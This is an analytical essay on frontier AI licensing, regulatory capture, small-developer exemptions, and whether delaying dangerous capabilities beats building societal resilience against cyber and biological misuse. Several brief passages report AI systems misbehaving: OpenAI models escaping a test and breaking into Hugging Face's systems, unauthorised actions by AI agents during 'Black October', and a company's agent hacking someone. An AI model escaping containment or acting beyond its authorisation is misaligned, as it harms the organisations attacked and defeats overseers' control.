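The best-studied recent example of such effects in the technology industry is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It imposed new duties on companies of every size that handle Europeans' personal data, though it is not a licensing law. Since 25 May 2018, regulators have been able to fine offenders up to 4 percent of their global revenue.

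*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracks the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used to show advertisements, count visitors or host content. It compares data from just before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018 with 13 further rounds of data from the following six months. Within a week, the average number of suppliers per site fell 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose 17 percent. Companies owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

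Small suppliers lost business here even if they could afford to comply. A website could get into trouble for sharing data with a careless supplier, so it had a reason to prefer well-known ones. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests the websites' own choices caused the increase.

The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, possibly because regulators did not fine anyone over these practices until late 2020. Concentration among advertising suppliers was still 6 percent higher than before. Johnson and colleagues trust their first-week results more than the later ones because they had no unaffected websites for comparison. Websites had been adding suppliers for years, so their use of suppliers might have grown more without the law. The study also has no price data, so it does not show whether the large suppliers charged more.

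The GDPR seems to have had a larger effect on new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47 percent. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Developers often cannot predict which apps people will like, so a cost that discourages them from trying also prevents some successes.

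Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. Apps also became less intrusive, but the estimate does not include the value of the added privacy. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

The law may not have caused the whole decline. It applied to any app with European users, so the researchers had no good group of unaffected apps to compare with, and the number of new apps began falling before the law took effect. They attribute the early fall to developers preparing for the law and note that Apple's store had a similar decline. A change in Google's policies is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a general slowdown in the app market could have affected both stores. The study also does not show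 that large developers gained what small ones lost.

### Evidence from medical devices

Medical devices provide a closer comparison with licensing, because the US Food and Drug Administration must approve many of them before sale. In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers compared types of device whose requirements the agency had relaxed with types whose requirements it had not. More companies entered the markets with looser rules, and innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms. Deaths and serious injuries from defective devices did not measurably increase. The unaffected devices serve as a comparison group, which makes this a better test than the studies of the GDPR. But the agency presumably relaxed the rules for devices it already considered fairly safe, so the results are a poor guide to what would happen if it stopped reviewing the riskiest ones.

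An approval system can put the first company to enter a market at a disadvantage. In a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices, Ariel Dora Stern found that the first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than later ones. Small firms were less likely to be first, perhaps because they could not afford the wait. Reviews became faster once the Food and Drug Administration had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Washington's 2026 approach to AI relied on classified tests and an unpublished framework, so new developers had no such guidelines to follow.

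### What carries over to AI

A licence for frontier models with a high threshold might cover only a few developers, whereas the GDPR applied to a student with a free app as well as to Google. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests that lawmakers can worry less about holding back innovation when rules affect a few large companies with stable funding, as in frontier AI, than when they affect many start-ups. Fixed compliance costs also matter less when the product is so expensive to develop. A compliance bill of $5 million would add 1 percent to the cost of a $500 million training run, but could exceed the entire cost of developing an app.

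Small AI developers that the law exempted from licensing could still lose cautious customers. A bank might prefer a licensed supplier because the licence would help it defend its choice if something went wrong. An exempt developer would then have to get a licence it did not legally need or lose the bank's business.

The size of the penalties also matters. Websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more suppliers than those with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because fines depend on global revenue, so even a few European visitors exposed a site to a large penalty. Anthropic has proposed penalties tied to global revenue for AI developers. A foreign company with few American customers might leave the American market in response, and the remaining developers would have one fewer competitor.

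### What AI companies have asked for

OpenAI has changed its position several times. Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In June 2026 the company proposed mandatory testing by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. But under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were late (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

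*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. This proposal is closer to the licensing Altman wanted in 2023 than to his position in 2025.

Other companies disagree with OpenAI and with one another. The table draws on a comparison of five developers in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) and adds the chip designer Nvidia and the venture capital firm a16z.

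| Company | What it has asked for | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A government power to block dangerous models from large developers | Sells access to hosted models and has published no weights |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Would keep more control over when it releases a model |
| Microsoft | Licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them (2023) | Owns many such data centres |
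| Meta | No review before release, but government access to models during training | Wants to release models without delay |
| Nvidia | No broad restrictions on open-weight models | Sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model |
| a16z | Exemptions based on a company's revenue | Invests in start-ups |

Some companies have resisted much milder measures than a licence. Executive Order 14409 made government review voluntary, but the signing of an earlier draft was still cancelled in May 2026 after David Sacks raised the industry's fears with the president. TensorFeed reports that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called the president, though it gives the wrong date for the cancelled signing. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late June, AI executives who had supported President Trump's promise of deregulation were complaining that his improvised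 controls were worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

Anthropic has gone furthest in asking for regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that governments should treat frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block or reverse a release. He said the company would back its legislative proposals with substantial money. In November he also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. Sacks called this plan regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote him saying that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

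### Whether this is regulatory capture

The simplest version of the capture theory, that large AI companies as a group expect a licence to protect them, fits this record badly. Some of them helped to stop the May draft, which they should have welcomed as a first step if the theory were right. Meta, one of the richest, rejects all review before release. OpenAI asked for a licence when it led the market and later opposed one, which suggests that it did not see licensing as a dependable way to protect its lead.

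The companies' positions tend to match their business interests. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign the open letter against restricting open-weight models, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed days later. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that this left Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not signed. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the large American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their sales.

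Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the warnings are sincere. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also says that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. Amodei, for example, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he worked on AI risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded.

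This is good evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell their products or shut out rivals. It is weaker evidence on whether the laws they propose would protect them. Researchers can fear extinction and still oppose a licence, and in Yandle's example the Baptists were sincere while the bootleggers still made money. A company can also believe in the danger and prefer the remedy that hurts it least.

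Anthropic's proposals would restrict Anthropic too, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks although no law required it to. This is some evidence of sincerity, because a delay gives competitors time to catch up. A delay that applied to every developer would hurt Anthropic less. If developers earn much of a frontier model's money before a better one appears, as Dean Ball argues, slowing the whole industry would give every existing developer longer to earn it. A rule that did this could be profitable for incumbents even if they supported it only for safety, so lawmakers should judge its effect on competition separately from its supporters' motives.

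### Exempting small developers

The usual answer to the problem of fixed costs is to exempt small developers, but companies disagree about which developers count as small. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would regulate a model only if its training used more than 10^25 operations and its developer either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on research and development.

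Sacks objects to the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. In November he said that training a leading model now takes about 10^27, 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. In October he had warned that a bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

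His objection would be strong against a law based on computing alone. But under Anthropic's June proposal, a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a small research budget would be exempt no matter how much computing it used. The word "eventually" still matters, because the proposal's summary does not say that the dollar amounts would rise over time. As the industry grew, more companies would exceed them without being near the frontier.

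Custom models need separate treatment. Suppose a hospital spends $5,000 adapting an open-weight model that originally took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. If the law counts the original training, the hospital has crossed the computing threshold. A test based on company size would exempt the hospital because it earns little or nothing from AI.

In discussing how to define an AI start-up, a16z argues that neither computing power nor training cost separates small developers from large ones, and that revenue may work better. Revenue is easy to measure, but a developer can spend billions before it sells anything. *Be It Enacted*, an article in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, contrasts Character.AI, which has many users but probably a modest research budget, with Safe Superintelligence, which spends large sums on research. Ball would give the two companies different duties. For instance, Character.AI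 would have to tell the public how its chatbots behave, because so many people use them.

Any exemption that gives new companies room to grow also leaves some capable models unregulated. A developer with low revenue and a research budget of $900 million would be exempt from Anthropic's rules but could spend $420 million on a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. Harris's $100,000 threshold had the opposite problem, because it could have covered a university laboratory.

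### Whether a threshold stops companies from growing

An exemption protects a small company only until the company outgrows it. Suppose that developers with revenue under $500 million are exempt, that compliance costs $5 million a year, and that a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. Crossing the threshold would cut its profit by about $5 million, and it would need another $25 million in revenue to make that up. It may therefore prefer to stay just below the threshold until it expects to pass $525 million.

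France provides evidence that companies respond to such incentives. Many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. Some productive companies had evidently stayed small to avoid the rules, and this protected their larger competitors.

Successful AI companies grow much faster than most French firms. A developer whose revenue doubled every year would go from $500 million to $525 million in less than a month, so it would have little reason to limit its growth. One growing at 10 percent a year would need about six months. If compliance cost $25 million instead, a developer would have to reach $625 million to recover its profit, which would take even the faster-growing one about four months.

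Delay could deter growth more than these costs would. If crossing the line meant waiting 90 days before every release, a company might lose customers to rivals that were still exempt, or sell itself to an incumbent that already had a compliance department. A law could reduce this problem by introducing duties gradually or giving a company a year to prepare after it crossed the line. The government could also pay for the required tests, which would remove much of the fixed cost but not the delay.

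### Concentration without a licence

Frontier AI development is already concentrated, even though the United States has never required a licence to train a model. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. The main barrier to entry is the cost of training. A start-up that cannot raise $1 billion for a training run would still be unable to become a frontier developer if Congress saved it $5 million in compliance costs.

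Kapoor and Narayanan argue that licensing would make this concentration worse. Their argument is most convincing for restrictions on open-weight models. Many smaller businesses compete by adapting free models, so they can enter the market without paying for a frontier training run. A ban on publishing weights would deny them this option even if they never needed a licence themselves.

Stout (2026) says in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that such a ban would give a few American firms "a legally protected moat". Stout adds that if poor security lets competitors copy these firms' models through fraudulent accounts, banning the competitors' models would protect the firms from the results of their carelessness. The firms would then have less reason to improve their security. The risk to competition therefore depends heavily on what a licence covers. Requiring five rich companies to test their hosted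 models would change the market much less than stopping everyone else from using free ones.

Supporters of restriction can answer that some free models may be too dangerous to publish, regardless of their effect on competition. If a model could help a novice start an epidemic, keeping it private would be well worth higher chatbot prices. But that argument applies only to models with a particular dangerous ability, and a general ban would also remove competing models that lack it.

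### What competition law can do

Governments could license AI and rely on competition law to stop large companies from abusing their position. They could use their existing merger powers to block an incumbent from buying a promising start-up as it approached a licensing threshold. But monopoly lawsuits are slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the court did not decide on remedies until September 2025. AI developers can release and replace several generations of models in that time.

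Antitrust law also offers little protection against capture. Since the 1960s, the Supreme Court has generally held that companies do not break antitrust law by lobbying for laws that hurt their competitors, because people have a right to petition their government. If Congress passed a licensing law that kept start-ups out, the companies that had lobbied for it would generally not have broken antitrust law by doing so.

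Antitrust law hinders some measures that developers say they need for safety. If leading laboratories privately agreed to release new models more slowly, a court might treat this as competitors agreeing to limit supply. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July for a narrow exemption that would let laboratories share information about threats. Laboratories can warn each other about new kinds of attack without agreeing on when to release models, so an exemption for sharing warnings need not permit agreements about release dates.

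A licensing law could include protections for competition. It could forbid any limit on the number of licences and bar holders from selling them, so that nobody profited from keeping them scarce. Congress could also require a competition authority to assess each proposed rule before it took effect. Britain's privacy and competition regulators took a step towards this kind of cooperation in 2021, when they acknowledged that their aims can conflict in digital markets and promised to work together more closely.

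## Delay as the aim of control, and defence as the alternative

Protecting competition makes a licence less harmful, but a government still needs a reason to impose one. The usual reason is to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Sceptics reply that this cannot last. Supporters of restriction reasonably answer that even a temporary control can delay misuse and reduce the number of people capable of it while the control lasts.

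### What a leaky control can achieve

Suppose 1,000 criminals want a new hacking model that its developer offers only to vetted defenders. Fifty get in at once with stolen accounts, and the other 950 wait six months for an equally good open-weight model. The control failed to stop some criminals on the first day and stopped none after six months, but it kept 95 percent of them from using such a model for half a year. If software companies spent that time fixing the flaws the model could find, all 1,000 criminals would also get less out of it afterwards.

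The control achieves less than this count suggests if the 50 are the most skilled. An intelligence service with one stolen account may do more damage than hundreds of petty thieves, and is also the most likely to get past a check.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, named this interval the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It is the limited time between when a frontier model first has a dangerous ability and when anyone can get that ability. AISI uses the similar term "preparation time" for the months in which defenders have the best hosted models and attackers do not yet have an equivalent without safeguards. Toner's idea is broader because it includes many preparations that need no AI, such as stockpiling masks or planning how an economy would recover from a large cyberattack.

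Toner offers the buffer as an alternative to permanent restriction, which she thinks would need more and more surveillance and still fail. She therefore supports only limited efforts to postpone the spread. Better forecasts also lengthen the buffer, she argues, because preparation can start sooner. When OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, Toner considered that forecast clear enough for preparation to begin.

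She also describes how the strategy could fail. Several new threats might arrive at once, or the necessary changes might take too long. Somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

### How much a delay is worth

A simple model shows what the value of a delay depends on. Let exposure be the damage that attackers could do with a capability on the day they get it, and suppose that defenders' work halves it every h months. After a delay of D months, the remaining share of the exposure is

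2^(−D/h)

| Delay | h = 3 months | h = 6 months | h = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 63% | 79% | 89% |
| 6 months | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 12 months | 6% | 25% | 50% |

A six-month delay therefore helps a great deal if defenders work fast, but much less if they work slowly. The benefit depends only on the ratio of the delay D to h, so halving h helps as much as doubling D.

By the same formula, a restriction can defeat its own purpose if it also keeps the model from most defenders. If h then rises from 3 months to 12, a six-month delay leaves 71 percent of the exposure instead of 25 percent. Hugging Face faced a similar problem in July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into its systems. According to Aspen Digital, safeguards on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, so it ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines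 instead.

The model can also account for leaks. If attackers responsible for a share L of the exposure get the capability at once, the remaining exposure is L + (1 − L) × 2^(−D/h). With a leak of 20 percent, a delay of six months and an h of three months, 40 percent of the exposure remains, so the control still removes 60 percent.

The model leaves out the harm that a delay prevents while it lasts. If attackers would have done $100 million of damage a month, a six-month delay prevents $600 million of damage even if defenders do nothing. The model also assumes h stays constant, although defenders usually make the easy repairs first and programmers keep writing new code with new flaws.

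### The head start under Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to create such a buffer when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that the company committed $100 million in usage credits to the launch partners, mostly large technology firms, and to more than 40 other organisations, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The buffer lasted about four months, until GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview in mid-August.

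The programme found flaws much faster than people could fix them. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had listed 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. It had confirmed 1,587 serious ones and reported about 530 to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, who had patched 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up. The counts are Anthropic's own, and Aspen Digital notes that the company did not publish the underlying data.

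These numbers allow a rough estimate of h. If all 530 reports went out on the first day, maintainers fixed 14 percent of the flaws in 45 days. At that pace, the number of unpatched flaws halves about every seven months, and two thirds would remain after a four-month head start. Many reports went out later, so the true pace was probably faster. But the estimate leaves out more than 1,000 confirmed flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported. Including them raises h to about 21 months.

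A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Organisations have most reason to quickly fix the flaws that attackers are known to be using, yet Aspen Digital puts the median time to a full repair of these flaws at 43 days, up from 32.

Project Glasswing seems to have sped up discovery, judging by Mosk's comparison of companies with and without access. There is now a shortage of people who can check reports, write fixes and install them. A longer delay would help them only if someone also paid for more people to do this work.

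The programme also appears to have left out the main manufacturers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. Their products run power grids and water plants, where a successful attack could do much more harm than one on an office network.

### Black October

Two months after GLM-5.3's launch, so many serious vulnerabilities and break-ins came to light that security experts called the month "Black October". The most important discovery was php2shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Lake (2026) reports in *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane* that researchers found the flaws, which were about ten years old, with the help of AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first said it had seen no attacks using them. Five days later it added them to its list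 of flaws under attack and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix affected systems.

This was part of a longer trend. In August, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing code, about two days after it was disclosed, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. At the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities were being discovered and exploited. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reported that exploitation had grown by almost 100 percent.

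When defenders find and fix flaws, they can temporarily increase the risk of attack. Once a company releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed and attack everyone who has not updated. IAPS cites figures showing that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The average excludes the many flaws that attackers never exploited. But for the flaws that matter most, attackers now need hours to develop an attack, while defenders typically need weeks to install the patch.

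*AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes fears of a far worse outcome, a "hackpocalypse" in which hackers using AI take down large parts of the internet. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and prominent supporter of open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that such fears were exaggerated. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview and had been public for over a month, with little sign of unusual harm. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April.

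Lambert partly took this back on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry maintains software, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability instead of catastrophe. This was a smaller reversal than his title suggests, because he had already written in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that spring that an open model at Mythos level was a more nuanced case than earlier scares.

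His best argument is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. A criminal would still have to put such a site online and lure people to it before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

However, what happened after August is weak evidence of what would have happened in April had an open model this capable been released then. Defenders had used Mythos Preview for four months before GLM-5.3 appeared, so attackers who downloaded the open model faced software that was already somewhat safer. A supporter of restriction can credit that delay for the quiet September. Lambert's evidence counts against predictions of immediate disaster from any open model at that level, but it doesn't show whether the model was harmless or the delay prevented harm.

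Black October does not settle the matter either. Lake's list of incidents includes human error and unauthorised actions by AI agents, and the PHP flaws became known because researchers reported them. Nobody has shown how many of the month's attacks relied on open-weight models.

### Six weeks that gain two or three days

Anthropic is delaying training as well as release, by starting its next model at least six weeks late. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

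The effect is much smaller in a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The forecast assumes that the company's other research continues. Staff can still run smaller experiments and improve their methods, and the postponed training run then benefits from what they learn.

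In the delay model, a delay of two and a half days leaves 98 percent of the exposure even if h is only 3 months. But the forecast is about when capabilities arrive, and Anthropic's stated purpose was to be better prepared when they do. If six weeks of work prevented a thief from copying the weights, the benefit could be much larger than that of a two- or three-day delay.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model in AI research would have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day version that Anthropic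 has adopted would delay it by 37 days. They consider these delays small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on one forecasting model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

Delaying a model's release and delaying its training address different dangers. Under Project Glasswing the model already existed, so defenders could use it to find flaws before criminals had anything like it. Postponing training gives defenders no such tool. But if the danger is that developers lose control of the model, withholding it from the public helps little, because it is already running inside the company. Toner excludes this danger from her argument because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

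Amodei wrote in September that slower progress would give risk prevention "time to keep up". Lifland's group thinks that learning to control superintelligence with high confidence would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States could not slow down that long on its own without losing its lead over China. If the group is right, solving this problem would take so long that a few weeks of delay would hardly matter.

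### Resilience in place of restriction

Many sceptics would rather shorten h than lengthen D. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. The paper recommends adaptation alongside controls on development, which become less practical as the number of developers grows.

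In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet, and that governments should prefer resilience to non-proliferation, which means trying to stop dangerous models from spreading. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. A spam filter, a browser that warns about fake sites and a bank that checks unusual payments can all stop the theft, whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

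A 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single barrier. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it has no other defence ready. The essay points out that teenagers could bring down major shopping sites with malicious software in the early days of the internet. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and learning to distribute patches quickly, while governments did not restrict computers.

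Their closest precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Fuzzers have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download one. They became mainly a defensive tool because defenders knew their own systems better and invested more in testing them. But a fuzzer usually finds only an input that crashes a program, and a skilled person then has to turn the crash into an attack. IAPS reports that Mythos Preview could do this itself and combined four flaws to break through a browser's defences. The precedent is therefore a better argument for free access to tools that find flaws than for free access to tools that exploit them.

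Resilience would require organisations to act quickly, and in June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies told boards and executives to do so within months, not years. Nobody can patch everything in time, so one of the most useful measures is containment, as a security executive explains in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. An organisation finds out which of its computers can communicate with each other and cuts the connections it does not need. A hospital might block a receptionist's computer from reaching the machines that control its drug pumps. An attacker who breaks into that computer then cannot use it to reach the pumps, even with a previously unknown flaw.

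Uren admits that tightening security across government and business would be "a heavy lift". Kapoor and Narayanan say it has not happened because restricting AI takes one order to a few companies, while resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among thousands of organisations, which the federal government is bad at arranging. Congress has let even basic programmes run short of money, and IAPS wants it to restore funding to a centre that helps state and local governments share information about attacks.

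The biggest weakness in the sceptics' case is that they compare restriction as governments practise it, including leaks and arbitrary decisions, to resilience as a competent government would fund it. Hardening hospitals would be the better policy, but it will not help patients if hospitals are no safer in two years than they are today.

### Rules on use, and liability

Sceptics also want laws to target harmful acts instead of tools. A 2025 American law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Prosecutors do not need to know which model produced the image, and the law still applies when new models appear. It does not restrict people who use image models lawfully.

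A rule on use works only if someone can find the offender. The man who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude and Codex was breaking the law all along, and OALABS could identify him mainly because of his CV. A more careful hacker would have stayed anonymous.

Liability can give developers a reason to be careful even if nobody catches the criminal. Under ordinary negligence law, a company has to pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei wants to keep this rule alongside new regulation, and says that complying with the regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and both think liability is not enough by itself.

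Liability alone gives a developer too little financial reason to prevent a very large disaster. If a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on a precaution, even one that would remove the whole risk. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though no insurer could pay $1 trillion either.

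Open-weight models make liability harder to apply. Strict liability could amount to a ban, because a developer who had to pay for all the harm that strangers did with a published model would probably stop publishing. A negligence rule is milder, because a court would consider whether the developer tested the model and took sensible precautions before release. But an American victim who won a negligence case against a Chinese developer such as Z.ai might never collect the money.

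The case for liability is clearest when a company's own agent does the damage. Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant whom Lake interviewed, wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI hacks somebody, because the companies own the AI and keep the profits. Civil liability would already cover many of these cases. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors normally also have to prove intent or serious recklessness, which is difficult if nobody at the company expected the agent to attack anyone.

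### Where defence is slow

The case for relying on defence is strongest in software, because developers can send out repairs quickly. A program also contains a limited number of flaws, and AI can check new code before anyone runs it. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in Lake's article that AI has made attacks cheaper without speeding up defence, but he thinks this may be temporary because AI could eventually install patches automatically. If he is right, a delay of a few months is most valuable now, while attackers have the advantage.

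Machines that control physical processes are much harder to patch. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations in which only 15 percent patched such systems at least once a month. Nearly half said they lacked staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about interrupting operations. Some equipment is so old that its manufacturer no longer writes patches. In the delay model, this equipment has the same effect as a leak. If it accounts for a fifth of the exposure, no delay can bring the remaining share below 20 percent. Disconnecting such machines from other networks protects them better than delay does.

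Defending against biological threats is harder still. Even the first Covid vaccines, developed extraordinarily fast, took from January to December 2020 to reach the public. A vaccine against one virus may do nothing against the next. If better vaccines, ventilation and disease monitoring halved exposure every five years, 93 percent of it would remain after a six-month delay.

The delay still has value. If releasing a model created a 1 percent chance each year of an epidemic that did $1 trillion of damage, keeping it private for another six months would avoid an expected loss of about $5 billion, even if defences did not improve. In biology, a delay helps mainly by preventing harm while it lasts, so supporters have reason to want a long one. Years of delay would require developers in several countries to hold back their weights, and China and the United States have not agreed to do this.

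The alternative is to block the later steps of an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in these checks. A screening rule works equally well whether a terrorist learned from a chatbot or studied biology. It can also take effect within months, so it may reduce exposure much sooner than a new vaccine would. Buyers can get around it by finding a supplier who does not screen or by using a machine to make the DNA themselves.

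### What both camps accept

The two camps partly agree. Toner found that many people who call for non-proliferation would, when pressed, settle for delaying open releases by a year or two to give defenders a head start. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and they consider Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

Several policies have support from both sides:

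- Defenders should get the best models early. This would have to include hospitals, utilities and volunteer programmers as well as large technology companies.
- Companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen their orders. Howard, who opposes licensing altogether, also wants controls on machines that print DNA.
- Governments should help people check reports and install patches. Aspen Digital warns that giving defenders a powerful model without this help produces "noise without signal".
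- Developers should disclose more about their models and let outsiders audit them, and the law should protect independent safety researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan say both camps support these measures, but that the federal government has taken no concrete action on them.

They still disagree about whether officials should be able to block a model. Lifland and Amodei want the government to have this power, though Lifland expects disputes over how it would be used. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would also ban open weights or restrict researchers' travel. Without stated limits, Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for control to grow as models improve. Under Amodei's proposal, for example, a government agency could extend the waiting period substantially.
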